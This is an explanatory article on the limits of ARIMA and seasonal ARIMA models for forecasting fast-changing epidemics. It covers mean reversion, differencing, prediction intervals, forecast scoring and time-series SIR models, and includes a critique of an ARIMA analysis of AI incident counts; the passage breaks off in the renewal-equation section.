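# The limits of ARIMA and similar time-series models for forecasting fast-changing epidemics

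## What an ARIMA model is and what makes an epidemic change quickly

An autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model is a statistical rule for forecasting a series of numbers from its own past. It multiplies the latest values and the latest forecast errors by fixed weights and adds up the results. Epidemiologists have used ARIMA models for influenza, dengue, malaria, tuberculosis and COVID-19, mostly to predict cases, hospital admissions or deaths over the coming weeks or months. The equations do not represent infection, and economists use the same ones to forecast exports and stock prices. Forecasters have long disagreed about whether such a rule can keep up with an outbreak that doubles in a week and then starts to decline.

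The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out the ARIMA method in 1970 in *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*, and disease surveillance adopted it about a decade later. At the CDC, the US disease-control agency, Choi and Thacker proposed replacing the agency's regression with time-series forecasts of expected pneumonia and influenza deaths in *An evaluation of Influenza mortality surveillance, 1962–1979* (1981). *Mortality during influenza epidemics in the United States, 1967-1978* (1982) then used a time-series analysis to estimate the excess deaths in eight epidemics. They wanted to know the ordinary level of mortality so that they could subtract it from the observed deaths. Models whose forecasts drift back to the usual level are fairly well suited to estimating this baseline, which is a different task from forecasting the epidemic itself.

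### Building the model from five weeks of cases

Suppose the weekly case counts in an epidemic are 100, 120, 150, 190 and 240, and at the end of week 5 a forecaster wants to predict the count for week 6.

The autoregressive part is a regression of the series on itself. With one past value it reads

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the number of cases in week $t$, $c$ is a constant, $\phi_1$ is the weight on last week, and $\varepsilon_t$ is an unpredictable remainder that averages zero and has no correlation from one week to the next. Software estimates $c$ and $\phi_1$ from the data. Suppose they come out at 20 and 0.9. The forecast for week 6 is then 20 + 0.9 × 240 = 236, slightly below week 5, although cases have risen every single week. A model with $p$ past values has $p$ such weights.

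The moving-average part puts weights on the last $q$ forecast errors, one weight for each. OTexts' *ARIMA models* warns that this has little to do with the moving averages people use to smooth a bumpy chart. If the weight on the last error is 0.5 and the forecaster runs the combined rule from week 1 with a starting error of zero, the rule gives 204 for week 5, which is 36 too low. Half of that error, 18, is added to the next forecast, raising it from 236 to 254.

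Both parts presuppose a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and correlation over time do not change. A series that has gone from 100 to 240 in four weeks hardly qualifies. The remedy is differencing: replace the series by its week-to-week changes, here 20, 30, 40 and 50, forecast the next change, and add it back to the last count. That adding back is the "integrated" in the name. The team behind *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) used the simplest useful version on daily cases:

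$$\Delta y_t = c + \phi_1 \Delta y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$$

They chose differencing to absorb shifts in the level of incidence, and used only one autoregressive weight because they were fitting the model to short stretches of data. With $c = 0$ and $\phi_1 = 0.6$, the model forecasts that the invented series will grow by 0.6 × 50 = 30 in week 6, to 270, then by 18 in week 7 and about 11 in week 8. It therefore forecasts a slowing rise, whereas the undifferenced model with one past value forecast an immediate fall.

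In the notation ARIMA(p,d,q), p is the number of past values in the model, d is the number of times the forecaster differences the series, and q is the number of past errors in the model. The model above is an ARIMA(1,1,0). An ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is a random walk, and its forecast is the last observed value. Analysts almost never difference more than twice, according to OTexts, and unnecessary differencing creates patterns that are not in the data.

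Differencing assumes that one stretch of a series behaves much like any other, apart from its level or perhaps its level and trend (Box and Jenkins, book chapter hosted online by O'Reilly). For forecasting, Kang's *Nonstationary Time Series Models* (2026) states that the number of differences must stay right and the short-run dynamics must stay stable over the whole period ahead. An epidemic may not meet these conditions, because cases may behave differently as it rises and as it falls.

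Many diseases are also seasonal. A seasonal ARIMA model, or SARIMA, adds a second set of terms based on data from whole seasons earlier, and is written (p,d,q)(P,D,Q)s. The s is the length of the season (12 for monthly data, about 52 for weekly data, 7 for a weekly pattern in daily data), and the capital letters give the number of seasonal past values, differences and errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Applications and Comparisons of Four Time Series Models in Epidemiological Surveillance Data*, fitted such models to nine notifiable diseases in China. For typhoid fever they chose (1,0,0)(0,1,0) with a twelve-month season. Leaving out any constant, this model's forecast is the number of cases in the same month last year, plus a fraction of the amount by which last month's cases exceeded those of the same month a year earlier. If July had 130 cases against 100 the year before,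 last August had 110, and the fraction is one half, the forecast for this August is 125.

All nine of their chosen models used one seasonal difference and no ordinary one, and none had an order above one. *Stochastic modeling of empirical time series of childhood infectious diseases data* (Trottier, Philippe and Roy, 2006) likewise found simple models with a common structure for pertussis, mumps, measles and rubella in Canada. Small models seem to work well for established diseases. *A dynamic ensemble model for short-term forecasting in pandemic situations* left out seasonal terms because they would become effective only with at least two seasons of data, which are not available for a new disease.

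### Why forecasters usually log the counts

The analyst first has to decide whether to model the counts or their logarithms. Duke University's *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models* puts this decision at the first step. Taking logs makes sense for epidemics because infections multiply, so an outbreak growing by a steady percentage adds more cases every week. In the invented series, the raw changes climb from 20 to 50, while the changes in the natural logarithm are 0.18, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.23, close to constant after the first week. A weight on log changes therefore applies to the growth rate. With the same weight of 0.6 as before, next week's log change is 0.14, or growth of about 15%, and the forecast is 276.

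Taking logs also evens out the noise. A 10% fluctuation is 10 cases when the level is 100 and 1,000 cases when it is 10,000, but the two are about the same size on the log scale. Logs also keep forecasts from going negative, which is why *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) fitted its ARIMA models to log(1+x), adding one because zero admissions in a week would have no logarithm. However, the ARIMA(1,1,0) model above for daily COVID-19 cases used raw counts. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* sensibly recommends choosing the transformation from prior knowledge of the process, instead of trying several and keeping the one that makes the results look best.

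### What an epidemic does, and what changes its course

An epidemic curve plots new cases by date. In a textbook outbreak, it climbs faster and faster, then slows, peaks and declines. Early on, nearly everyone an infected person meets can catch the disease, but transmission slows as more of the people they meet are already immune, a process called susceptible depletion.

Epidemiologists track an epidemic's spread with the effective reproduction number, $R_t$, which is how many people one infected person infects on average under current conditions. Infections rise when $R_t$ is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. If one case would lead to two others in a population with no immunity, then immunity in half the population brings $R_t$ down to 1, other things being equal, and infections peak. Many people are still uninfected at that point. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*,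 use the standard transmission equations to show that an epidemic ends before everyone has been infected.

Other things are seldom equal. In *Real-Time Epidemiology and Acute Care Need Monitoring and Forecasting for COVID-19* the definition of $R_t$ takes in mixing patterns, public health measures, personal precautions, vaccine effectiveness, population turnover and the variants in circulation. Several of these can move within weeks, and they leave their mark on a case series in different ways:

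- Behaviour and public health measures can cut contacts in days. The case count responds only after the people infected since then have fallen ill, taken a test and entered the statistics.
- A new variant can hide inside a falling total. Suppose an old strain causes 1,000 cases a week and shrinks by 20% weekly, while a new one starts at 10 cases and doubles. The total falls for four weeks, from 1,010 to about 570, and only then turns up. Genetic sequencing would show the change earlier; the total cannot.
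- Immunity rises with infection and vaccination and wanes with time. Past cases do carry some information about it, since infections are what use up the susceptible. But surveillance catches only a fraction of infections, and an ARIMA model with a few lags does not keep a running total of them.
- Weather and the school calendar come round every year, so seasonal terms can carry their average effect. An unusually early cold spell is another matter.
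- Testing and reporting alter the count with no change in infection at all. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, mention dips over holidays and a rise at the end of a season when final reports come in.

Changes in behaviour, policy, variants and vaccination appear in a case series after a delay. A change in testing appears immediately, but looks like a change in the epidemic. Lauer and colleagues add that, unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of a large outbreak may prompt measures that prevent what it predicted, making it look wrong.

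One response is to add the drivers to the model as outside inputs. *Machine Learning for Infectious Disease Risk Prediction* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2023) describes autoregressive models that do this. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) deliberately avoided outside predictors because their relation to the epidemic can shift during an outbreak, and because many of the data sources, such as estimates of mobility and mask wearing, stopped in early 2022.

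### How forecasters keep score

Every forecast has an origin, the last date whose data it uses, and a horizon, how far past that date it extends. A four-week forecast from the end of week 5 is for week 9. Accuracy nearly always worsens as the horizon lengthens, so a claim that a model "works" means little without a stated horizon.

It also means little without something to beat. The usual opponent is the naive baseline, the forecast that the latest value will persist. Suppose week 6 of the invented series brings 290 cases. The naive forecast of 240 has an absolute error of 50 and the ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast of 270 has an error of 20. The ratio of the two is 0.4, and anything below 1 means that the model did better than persistence. (With invented weights this proves nothing about ARIMA, of course.)

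A single-number forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. The log score grades forecasts that give a probability for every possible outcome. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so a probability of 10% scores −2.3, 1% scores −4.6, and zero scores minus infinity. FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, set a minimum score of −10 so that one very bad forecast would not outweigh all the others.

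During COVID-19 most teams submitted ranges instead. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the measure that has since become standard. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty for any miss:

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside the range})$$

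Take an 80% range of 230 to 280 when 290 cases occur. The width is 50 and the miss of 10 costs 10 × 10 = 100, for a total of 150. A cautious range of 200 to 340 contains the outcome and scores 140, marginally better. The weighted interval score combines $K$ such ranges with the absolute error of the median forecast $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

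With a median of 270 and only the one range, the narrow forecast scores 16.7 cases and the cautious one 16.0 (lower is better). The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many groups, asked for a median and eleven ranges.

Different scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a wide forecast centred near 60 with a narrower one centred near 80, when the outcome is 190. The log score rates the first forecast better (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread makes 190 slightly more probable. The weighted interval score, for which lower is better, favours the second (87.8 against 103.9) because its centre is closer to the outcome. A hospital planning beds would probably also favour the second forecast.

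The scale used to score forecasts also matters, especially at turning points. Scoring on raw counts penalizes a forecast far more for overshooting the peak than for missing the low point and the upswing after it. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on the log scale, which penalized the two errors about equally and noticeably changed the ranking of the models.

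Researchers can test forecasts retrospectively or in real time. In a retrospective test, the researcher computes forecasts for past dates, ideally using only the data up to each forecast's starting point. In a real-time test, the forecaster submits forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Lauer and colleagues say that retrospective tests are useful but, strictly speaking, not forecasting. Their main hazard is that they may use final, corrected counts, whereas recent counts are incomplete when they first appear. In Thailand, only 75% of dengue haemorrhagic fever cases reached the health ministry within ten weeks, so forecasters there discarded the latest twelve weeks of data before fitting a model.

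The choice of model can also introduce hindsight. In another Thai exercise, the same researchers tried 202 models of annual dengue incidence. The model that best fitted the training years had 14 predictors, while the one that did best in cross-validation (predicting each training year from the others) had 5. A model with a single predictor beat the 5-predictor model on the later years that the researchers had held back.

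### Three complaints to test

The criticism that ARIMA forecasts revert to past averages just when an epidemic is departing from them may hold only for some model orders. The undifferenced and differenced models above forecast different directions for week 6. *A dynamic ensemble model for short-term forecasting in pandemic situations* presents the forecast as a deviation from the mean of a stationary series, which suggests mean reversion.

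The main substantive criticism of ARIMA is that it is linear. ARIMA models capture linear dependence and suit near-stationary conditions, according to *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026), but the spread of infection is neither linear nor near-stationary. Critics expect the forecasts to suffer most at turning points. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) shares this concern but also notes that a method that reacts quickly may respond to noise. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* chose ARIMA as a model that does not explicitly account for peaks but had still done reasonably well in earlier forecasting challenges. If the criticism is right, ARIMA should be less accurate than models that represent transmission, with the largest gap near the peak.

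Software that comes with the OTexts textbook chooses p, d and q automatically, which addresses the last complaint, that someone has to tune the model by hand. The textbook acknowledges that choosing these values can be difficult and that competent analysts will choose differently. Forecasters need to test whether automatic selection reduces accuracy, and whether orders that suited last month's data still suit an outbreak that has since changed course.

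## What the algebra says about forecasts returning to the mean

If a disease averages 100 cases a week and has just reached 1,000, a stationary model that uses only the latest value, called an AR(1), will forecast a fall, however fast cases have been rising. Rewriting the model in terms of distance from the average shows why.

The AR(1) has the equation $y_t = c + \phi y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. When $\phi$ lies between −1 and 1 the series has a long-run mean of $\mu = c/(1-\phi)$, and subtracting that mean from both sides gives

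$$y_t - \mu = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

Each week the series keeps a fraction $\phi$ of its distance from the mean and picks up a new error. *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* gets the longer forecasts by substituting this equation into itself. Two weeks ahead, the distance is $\phi^2$ times today's plus a mixture of two errors. After $h$ weeks it is $\phi^h$ times today's plus a mixture of $h$ errors. Those errors all lie in the future and average zero, so the forecast from origin $T$ leaves them out:

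$$\hat y_{T+h} = \mu + \phi^h\,(y_T - \mu)$$

### From 1,000 cases to 469

With a mean of 100, a current value of 1,000 and $\phi = 0.8$, the current value is 900 above the mean. The model shrinks this distance to 80% of its previous value each week, so it forecasts 820 cases next week, 676 in two weeks and 469 in four. If the outbreak is doubling every week, the counts will be 2,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The model therefore forecasts a decline from the first week while cases rise, and its four-week forecast is too low by a factor of 34.

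Once the analyst has fixed the mean and $\phi$, how the outbreak reached 1,000 doesn't affect the forecast, which is the same whether the outbreak has just doubled from 500 or just halved from 2,000.

The half-life is the horizon at which the forecast has covered half the distance back to the mean:

$$h_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \phi}$$

The forecast's distance from the mean halves in one week when $\phi = 0.5$, 3.1 weeks when it is 0.8, 6.6 weeks when it is 0.9 and about 23 weeks when it is 0.97. With $\phi = 0.97$, the four-week forecast from 1,000 cases would be 897, which is barely closer to the mean but still a bad forecast for a doubling outbreak. The strength of the complaint therefore depends a lot on the fitted $\phi$ and the forecast horizon.

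The formula also explains the odd forecast for the invented series of 100, 120, 150, 190 and 240 cases. A constant of 20 and a weight of 0.9 imply a mean of 200. Week 5, with 240 cases, was above that mean, so the model forecast a drop to 236. From week 4, with 190 cases, the same model would have forecast a rise of one case, to 191.

Taking logs does not help here. If the logarithm of the count follows an AR(1) with the same weight and a typical level of 100, the forecasts from 1,000 are about 631, 437 and 257 cases at one, two and four weeks. The model now shrinks the ratio of the count to its typical level instead of the difference between them, so the forecast falls faster when the count starts at ten times that level.

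Box and Jenkins's chapter *Forecasting* derives ARIMA forecasts by minimizing mean squared error, assuming the model is known exactly. If cases followed this AR(1), 469 would be the best forecast by that measure. But fitting the model to an outbreak assumes that 100 is still the relevant average and that every departure from it fades at the same rate, whatever the cause.

The forecast returns to the mean because of the restriction on $\phi$, not because the equation is linear. An outbreak that doubles weekly follows the linear rule $y_t = 2y_{t-1}$, which has a weight of 2. An ordinary least-squares line through the invented series has a weight of 1.33 and continues the growth, with a forecast of 308 for week 6. A stationary model cannot have such a weight, and *Non-seasonal ARIMA models*, in Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, applies the stationarity conditions to the autoregressive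 part of every ARIMA model. An analyst who wants the forecast to keep growing has to use differencing.

### More lags delay the return and can produce a peak

Adding past values and past errors changes the path back to the mean but not the destination. Kushnarev (2025), in *25 Spring 439/639 TSA*, proves this for every stationary model with $p$ past values and $q$ past errors, provided that one can recover the errors from the observed data. Past errors enter the forecast only for the first $q$ steps, since every later error is unknown and counts as zero. From then on the distance from the mean, $\hat w$, obeys

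$$\hat w_{T+h} = \phi_1 \hat w_{T+h-1} + \dots + \phi_p \hat w_{T+h-p}$$

When the roots of the autoregressive polynomial are distinct, the solution is a sum of $p$ terms, each a constant times a number $r_i$ raised to the power $h$. Stationarity requires every $r_i$ to have an absolute value below 1, so every term decays exponentially. The largest absolute value determines the decay rate at long horizons and can replace $\phi$ in the half-life formula. A model that uses only past errors has no such terms, and its forecast equals the mean exactly from step $q+1$ onwards.

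With two or more past values, the $r_i$ can be complex numbers, and then the forecast swings around the mean on its way back. The textbook's condition for two past values is $\phi_1^2 + 4\phi_2 < 0$, which weights of 1.6 and −0.8 satisfy. Suppose the mean is 100 and the last two weeks had 600 and then 1,000 cases. The forecasts for the next five weeks are 1,140, 1,044, 778, 430 and 86.

So a stationary ARIMA model can forecast a peak, and this one puts it a week ahead. The timing comes from weights fitted to earlier rises and falls, and it would be the same for a new variant in a population with no immunity. The sixth forecast, −187 cases, shows that the curve has little to do with an epidemic running out of people to infect.

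This behaviour can be useful where cycles are regular. Hitchcock's *STAT 520* fits a model that uses three past values to the square roots of a series of hare numbers, and the forecasts still rise and fall 25 years ahead, though they are slowly converging on the mean.

### Differencing changes where the forecast ends up

A differenced model also returns to a mean, but it is the mean of the changes. What happens to the number of cases depends on how often the analyst has differenced the series and on whether the model has a constant. *Non-seasonal ARIMA models* lists the six possibilities, and R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* adds which data determine each line:

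| Differences (d) | Long-run forecast without a constant | Long-run forecast with a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | The mean of the data |
| 1 | A flat line at a level set by the last few observations | A straight line whose slope is the mean change |
| 2 | A straight line with level and slope set by the last few observations | A quadratic curve |

Only the top row matches the complaint. Statisticians generally advise against the bottom right-hand cell, because a quadratic soon runs off to absurd values.

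The ARIMA(1,1,0) model for the invented series, which had no constant, illustrates the second row. It forecast further rises of 30, 18 and about 11 cases, each 60% of the one before. Continued indefinitely, the rises total $50 \times 0.6/(1-0.6) = 75$, so the forecast levels off at 315 cases, well above the series' average of 160 and even its highest value. If the model instead has a constant that makes its mean change equal the series' average rise of 35 cases a week, the forecast rises are 44, then about 40, then about 38, and they settle at 35 a week for ever.

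The choice of model makes a large difference in a fast outbreak. The table below shows what six models forecast after 500 cases last week and 1,000 this week. Only the first model has a constant, which gives it a mean of 100. The forecasts from models that use logged counts are medians.

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), weight 0.8 | 820 | 676 | 469 | 100 |
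| Random walk, ARIMA(0,1,0) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), weight 0.6 | 1,300 | 1,480 | 1,653 | 1,750 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) on logs, weight 0.6 | 1,516 | 1,945 | 2,472 | 2,828 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Up 500 a week for ever |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) on logs | 2,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | Doubling for ever |

All six are ARIMA models with fixed weights, and their four-week forecasts range from 469 to 16,000. The claim that ARIMA forecasts drift back to past averages is true only of the first. The ARIMA(1,1,0) models have a weaker form of this tendency. Without a constant, their forecast growth shrinks towards zero, so they will lag behind an outbreak whose growth doesn't slow.

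The last model matches the doubling exactly, but twenty weeks ahead it forecasts about a billion cases a week. Nothing in it represents the depletion of susceptible people, which would slow the growth. If the outbreak peaks next week, this model will do far worse than the random walk. Differencing to avoid the pull of the mean therefore exposes an analyst to the opposite error, overshooting.

### Seasonal models return to last year

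For seasonal diseases the complaint needs a different correction. In the typhoid model from China, leaving out any constant, the difference from the same month a year earlier follows an AR(1) with a mean of zero, so the forecast for up to a year ahead is

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-12} + \phi^h\,(y_T - y_{T-12})$$

The second term, the current excess over last year, shrinks as the distance from the mean did. In the earlier example, July's excess was 30 cases and the weight was one half, so the excess halves each month. If last September had 90 cases, the forecast for this September is 90 + 7.5 = 97.5. By January less than half a case of the excess is left, and the forecast nearly repeats last winter's counts.

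The model's forecasts return to last year's values rather than to a long-run average. Suppose October normally brings 80 cases but brought 400 last year because of a contaminated water supply. The model forecasts roughly 400 for this October too, whereas an average would have diluted the effect of the contamination. Similarly, if last year's season was absent, the model forecasts another absent season, which mattered after COVID-19.

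A seasonal moving-average term reduces this effect. If the model has only a seasonal difference and a weight of −0.6 on the error from one season ago, its October forecast is a weighted average of earlier Octobers, with 40% of the weight on last year's, 24% on the one before, 14% on the one before that, and so on. The model still has no fixed mean, but a single unusual year no longer determines the whole forecast.

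Forecasts from a seasonal model without seasonal differencing return to the overall mean. If the model has one seasonal past value with a weight of 0.6 and last October was 300 cases above average, it forecasts an excess of 180 for the next October, then 108, then 65, so the seasonal wave flattens each year. For models that use both kinds of differencing, according to R-bloggers, the sum of $d$ and the number of seasonal differences determines the long-run behaviour in the same way as before. With one ordinary and one seasonal difference, the sum is two, so without a constant the forecast repeats the seasonal shape along a sloping straight line.

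### How wide the intervals grow

A forecast of 469 cases would do less harm if it came with a range that reached 16,000. For the AR(1), the variance of the error $h$ weeks ahead is

$$V(h) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the one-week error. If $\sigma$ is 100 cases and $\phi$ is 0.8, the standard deviation is 128 at two weeks and 152 at four, and it can never exceed 167. The 95% interval at four weeks runs from 171 to 767. The outbreak is already above the top of that range, at 1,000 cases, when the forecaster makes the forecast, and if it keeps doubling it will reach 16,000 by the fourth week. Kushnarev shows that the ceiling exists for every stationary model and equals the spread of the series itself, so a forecaster who looks far enough ahead simply gets the historical mean and the historical variation around it.

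Differenced models have no such ceiling. A random walk accumulates one error per week, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon and reaches 200 at four weeks if $\sigma$ is again 100. In an ARIMA(1,1,0) the standard deviation grows faster, because an error next week also changes the growth that the model forecasts for later weeks. Kang writes the two-week error as $(1+\phi)\varepsilon_{T+1} + \varepsilon_{T+2}$. With $\phi = 0.6$, the standard deviation at four weeks is 348. For an ARIMA(0,2,0), where each error permanently changes the slope, it is 548. Beyond two differences, according to the online textbook chapter *13 ARIMA Models*, the intervals expand so fast that the forecasts are almost useless.

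These comparisons hold the one-week error fixed, but it would vary between real fits. How fast an interval widens depends on the fitted weights as well as on $d$. *Chapter 21 ARIMA models*, from an online textbook, fits an ARIMA(2,1,0)(3,1,0) with a seven-day season to transformed counts of Toronto's daily COVID-19 cases from March to November 2020. The forecast variance rose from 0.53 on the first day to 1.7 on the seventh, so the interval became about 1.8 times as wide within a week. *Forecasting with ARIMA models* (Wessa, 2026) reports expected errors that rose from 4% over the first twelve months to 28% beyond them for unemployment, but only from 2.7% to 3.1% for births.

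All of these intervals measure how far the series could stray if the model is right and only the random errors are unknown. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos warn in the *Forecasting* section of their textbook that the intervals tend to be too narrow. They leave out the uncertainty in the estimated weights and in the choice of $p$, $d$ and $q$, and they depend on past patterns continuing. Wessa gives an example of a pattern that didn't continue, in which the decision to withdraw from Iraq changed the level of a series on American soldiers. A lockdown or a new variant would presumably have a similar effect on a series of cases. A wider interval can cover some of this, but it is then of little use to a hospital.

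### Short records speed up the return

The algebra so far treats $\phi$ as known, but software has to estimate it, and for a stationary series with a short record the estimate tends to be too low. The analyst usually estimates the mean from the same few observations, so the estimated mean sits in the middle of those values, and the series seems to return to it more readily than to the true mean.

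A standard approximation for the average bias in an AR(1) with an estimated mean is

$$E[\hat\phi] - \phi \approx -\frac{1+3\phi}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations. For a true weight of 0.8 and 20 weeks of data the bias is −0.17, so a typical estimate is 0.63. That cuts the half-life from 3.1 weeks to 1.5. The four-week forecast from 1,000 cases, with the mean still at 100, drops from 469 to 242. With two years of weekly data the typical estimate is about 0.77, and the problem is much smaller. Box and Jenkins likewise say that errors in the estimated parameters seriously affect forecasts only when there are few data points, but the first months of an outbreak are exactly that situation.

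The same thing happens to a random walk, which has a true weight of 1 and no mean to return to. The large-sample distribution that Kang gives for the estimate (in a regression without a constant) implies that the estimate falls below 1 whenever the square of a standard normal variable is below 1, which happens about 68% of the time. An analyst who uses such an estimate uncorrected will forecast a return that the process does not contain, although with a long series the estimate will be so close to 1 that the return is very slow.

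Statistical tests don't fully settle whether to difference a series. The Dickey–Fuller test assumes a random walk unless there is strong evidence against it, while the KPSS test starts by assuming stationarity, as *13 ARIMA Models* explains. Twenty weeks of data may not be enough to overturn either assumption, so the analyst's choice of test could decide whether the forecast falls back towards an old average or stays where it is.

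The bias formula assumes that the AR(1) is the right model and that its weights stay fixed. It is of little use for a series that is mostly one steep rise. The least-squares weight for the five invented weeks, for example, was high, at 1.33. The bias matters more for an established disease with a short record than for the opening weeks of an epidemic.

### A model that only seems to revert

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies disease surveillance methods to reports of harm from AI systems. This recent application outside medicine is a good check on the points above because its description and its algebra lead to different conclusions. One of its series counts self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that relies on media reports. The series has 75 incidents in 128 months, with none in more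 than half of the months and no more than four in any month.

The study fitted an ARIMA(0,1,1) with a weight of $\theta = -0.954$ on the last error. The latest month, February 2025, had four incidents after a correction for late reports. The model forecast 0.8 incidents for each of the next twelve months, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The study describes this as "rapid mean reversion" towards a long-term average of about 0.8.

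But the model has one difference and no constant, and according to the table of long-run behaviour its forecast should be a flat line with no mean involved. Writing it out confirms this. The forecast for next month is this month's count plus $\theta$ times this month's error, and the error is the count minus the forecast made a month ago:

$$\hat y_{T+1} = y_T + \theta\,(y_T - \hat y_T) = 0.046\,y_T + 0.954\,\hat y_T$$

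This is simple exponential smoothing, which moves a running average a fixed fraction of the way toward each new observation. The fraction is $1+\theta$, here 4.6%. The forecast for the month after next treats the unknown error as zero, so it equals next month's forecast, and the forecasts are flat from the first step. The drop from 4 to 0.8 is the gap between one noisy observation and a running average that hardly moved, not a predicted decline over time.

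A forecast of 0.8 after a count of 4 means that the running average stood at about 0.65 the month before, so the four incidents raised it by 0.15. In this differenced model, 4.6% of each shock stays in the forecast permanently, although Abraham and colleagues say that shocks dissipate almost completely within one period. The 0.8 is a weighted average in which roughly the last 15 months carry half the weight, not the mean of the series, which the same study gives as 0.62.

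The interval is misleading in a similar way. In a differenced model it must widen without limit, yet the study prints the same range for all twelve months. Both are right. The added variance per month is only $0.046^2$, or 0.2%, of the one-month variance, and after a year the interval is about 1% wider, which disappears in the rounding. At that rate it would take well over a century to double. (The negative lower end is, as the study acknowledges, an artefact of using this model for small counts.)

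"Mean reversion" is a reasonable description of the incidents themselves. A weight so close to −1 often indicates that the series did not need differencing, and at exactly −1 the forecast would become the average of the whole record. The data may well consist of a steady low rate plus noise. Abraham and colleagues also tried an undifferenced AR(1), whose forecasts would have reverted to the mean in the strict sense. They preferred the ARIMA(0,1,1) because it had a lower AIC, a score that balances fit against the number of parameters. However, AIC values are not comparable between models that difference the data differently, as *Chapter 21 ARIMA models* points out about the Toronto models.

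The study's rules classed February 2025 as "Rapid Expansion", and it cites the ARIMA forecast as projecting a return to a calmer phase. But the forecast is weak evidence that an expansion is about to end, because the model would have forecast something similar almost regardless of the last count. It would have forecast 0.6 incidents after a month with none, and just under 1.0 after a month with eight. If incidents had jumped to four a month and stayed there, the forecast would have taken about 15 months to move halfway from its old level to four.

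## Why a fixed linear rule misses the course of an outbreak

A disease that passes from person to person needs someone to spread it and someone to catch it. In the simplest model, next week's new cases are therefore a product:

$$I_{t+1} = R_0\,\frac{S_t}{N}\,I_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t - I_{t+1}$$

Here $I_t$ is the number of new infections in week $t$, $S_t$ is the number of people still susceptible, $N$ is the population, and $R_0$ is the number of people one case would infect if everyone were susceptible. The equations assume that people mix evenly, infect others only in the week after their own infection, and are immune from then on. The effective reproduction number is $R_0 S_t/N$.

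The equation for new cases multiplies the latest case count by $S_t$, the starting number of susceptible people minus all cases since. ARIMA models cannot reproduce that product because their weights are fixed.

### An autoregression whose constant moves

In 2000 Bärbel Finkenstädt and Bryan Grenfell turned this product into a model that one can fit to case reports, the time-series SIR model (SIR stands for susceptible, infected, recovered). The version in Finkenstädt, Bjørnstad and Grenfell (2002), in *A stochastic model for extinction and recurrence of epidemics*, has two-week steps, because measles takes about two weeks from infection to recovery. Leaving out infections from other towns, the expected number of cases is

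$$\lambda_t = r_t\, y_{t-1}^{\alpha_1} S_{t-1}^{\alpha_2}$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is the previous number of cases and $r_t$ is a transmission rate that varies over the school year. The exponents allow for uneven mixing, and both equal 1 when everyone mixes with everyone. Taking logs gives

$$\log \lambda_t = \left[\log r_t + \alpha_2 \log S_{t-1}\right] + \alpha_1 \log y_{t-1}$$

This is an AR(1) on logged counts. The exponent $\alpha_1$ does the job of the weight $\phi$, and the bracket does the job of the constant $c$. In an ARIMA model $c$ is a single number, whereas the bracket changes every fortnight. Seasonal terms could carry the part that follows the school calendar. They can't carry the rest, because the number of susceptible people goes up with births and down with every case:

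$$S_t = S_{t-1} + B_t - y_t$$

A case from six months ago reduced the number of susceptible people by one, just as a case from last week did, but in a stationary ARIMA model the influence of an old observation fades.

Finkenstädt and colleagues replace $\log S$ with a straight-line approximation around its average, which allows ordinary regression to estimate the whole model. The time-series SIR model is therefore linear when the data include the number of susceptible people as an extra column. The nonlinearity is in how that number depends on past cases.

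Because nobody counts susceptible people directly, Bjørnstad, Finkenstädt and Grenfell (2002), in *Dynamics of Measles Epidemics*, reconstructed their number for 60 towns and cities in England and Wales from 1944 to 1966 by comparing cumulative births with cumulative reported cases. Nearly every child caught measles in those years, so births and infections had to balance in the long run, and the relation between the two totals gave the reporting rate (just over 50%). Departures from that relation showed when susceptible children were accumulating and when an epidemic was reducing their number. With this information in the model, chance mattered a good deal at the start of an epidemic but very little through most of its growth and decline. The method needs a long record and a disease that almost everyone catches, and a new virus meets neither condition.

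### An autoregression whose weights move

The renewal equation drops the assumption that people infect others in one week only. In the form that *Modeling COVID-19 Incidence by the Renewal Equation* credits to Fraser, it reads

$$i_t = R_t \sum_{k \ge 1} g_k\, i_{t-k}, \qquad \sum_k g_k = 1$$

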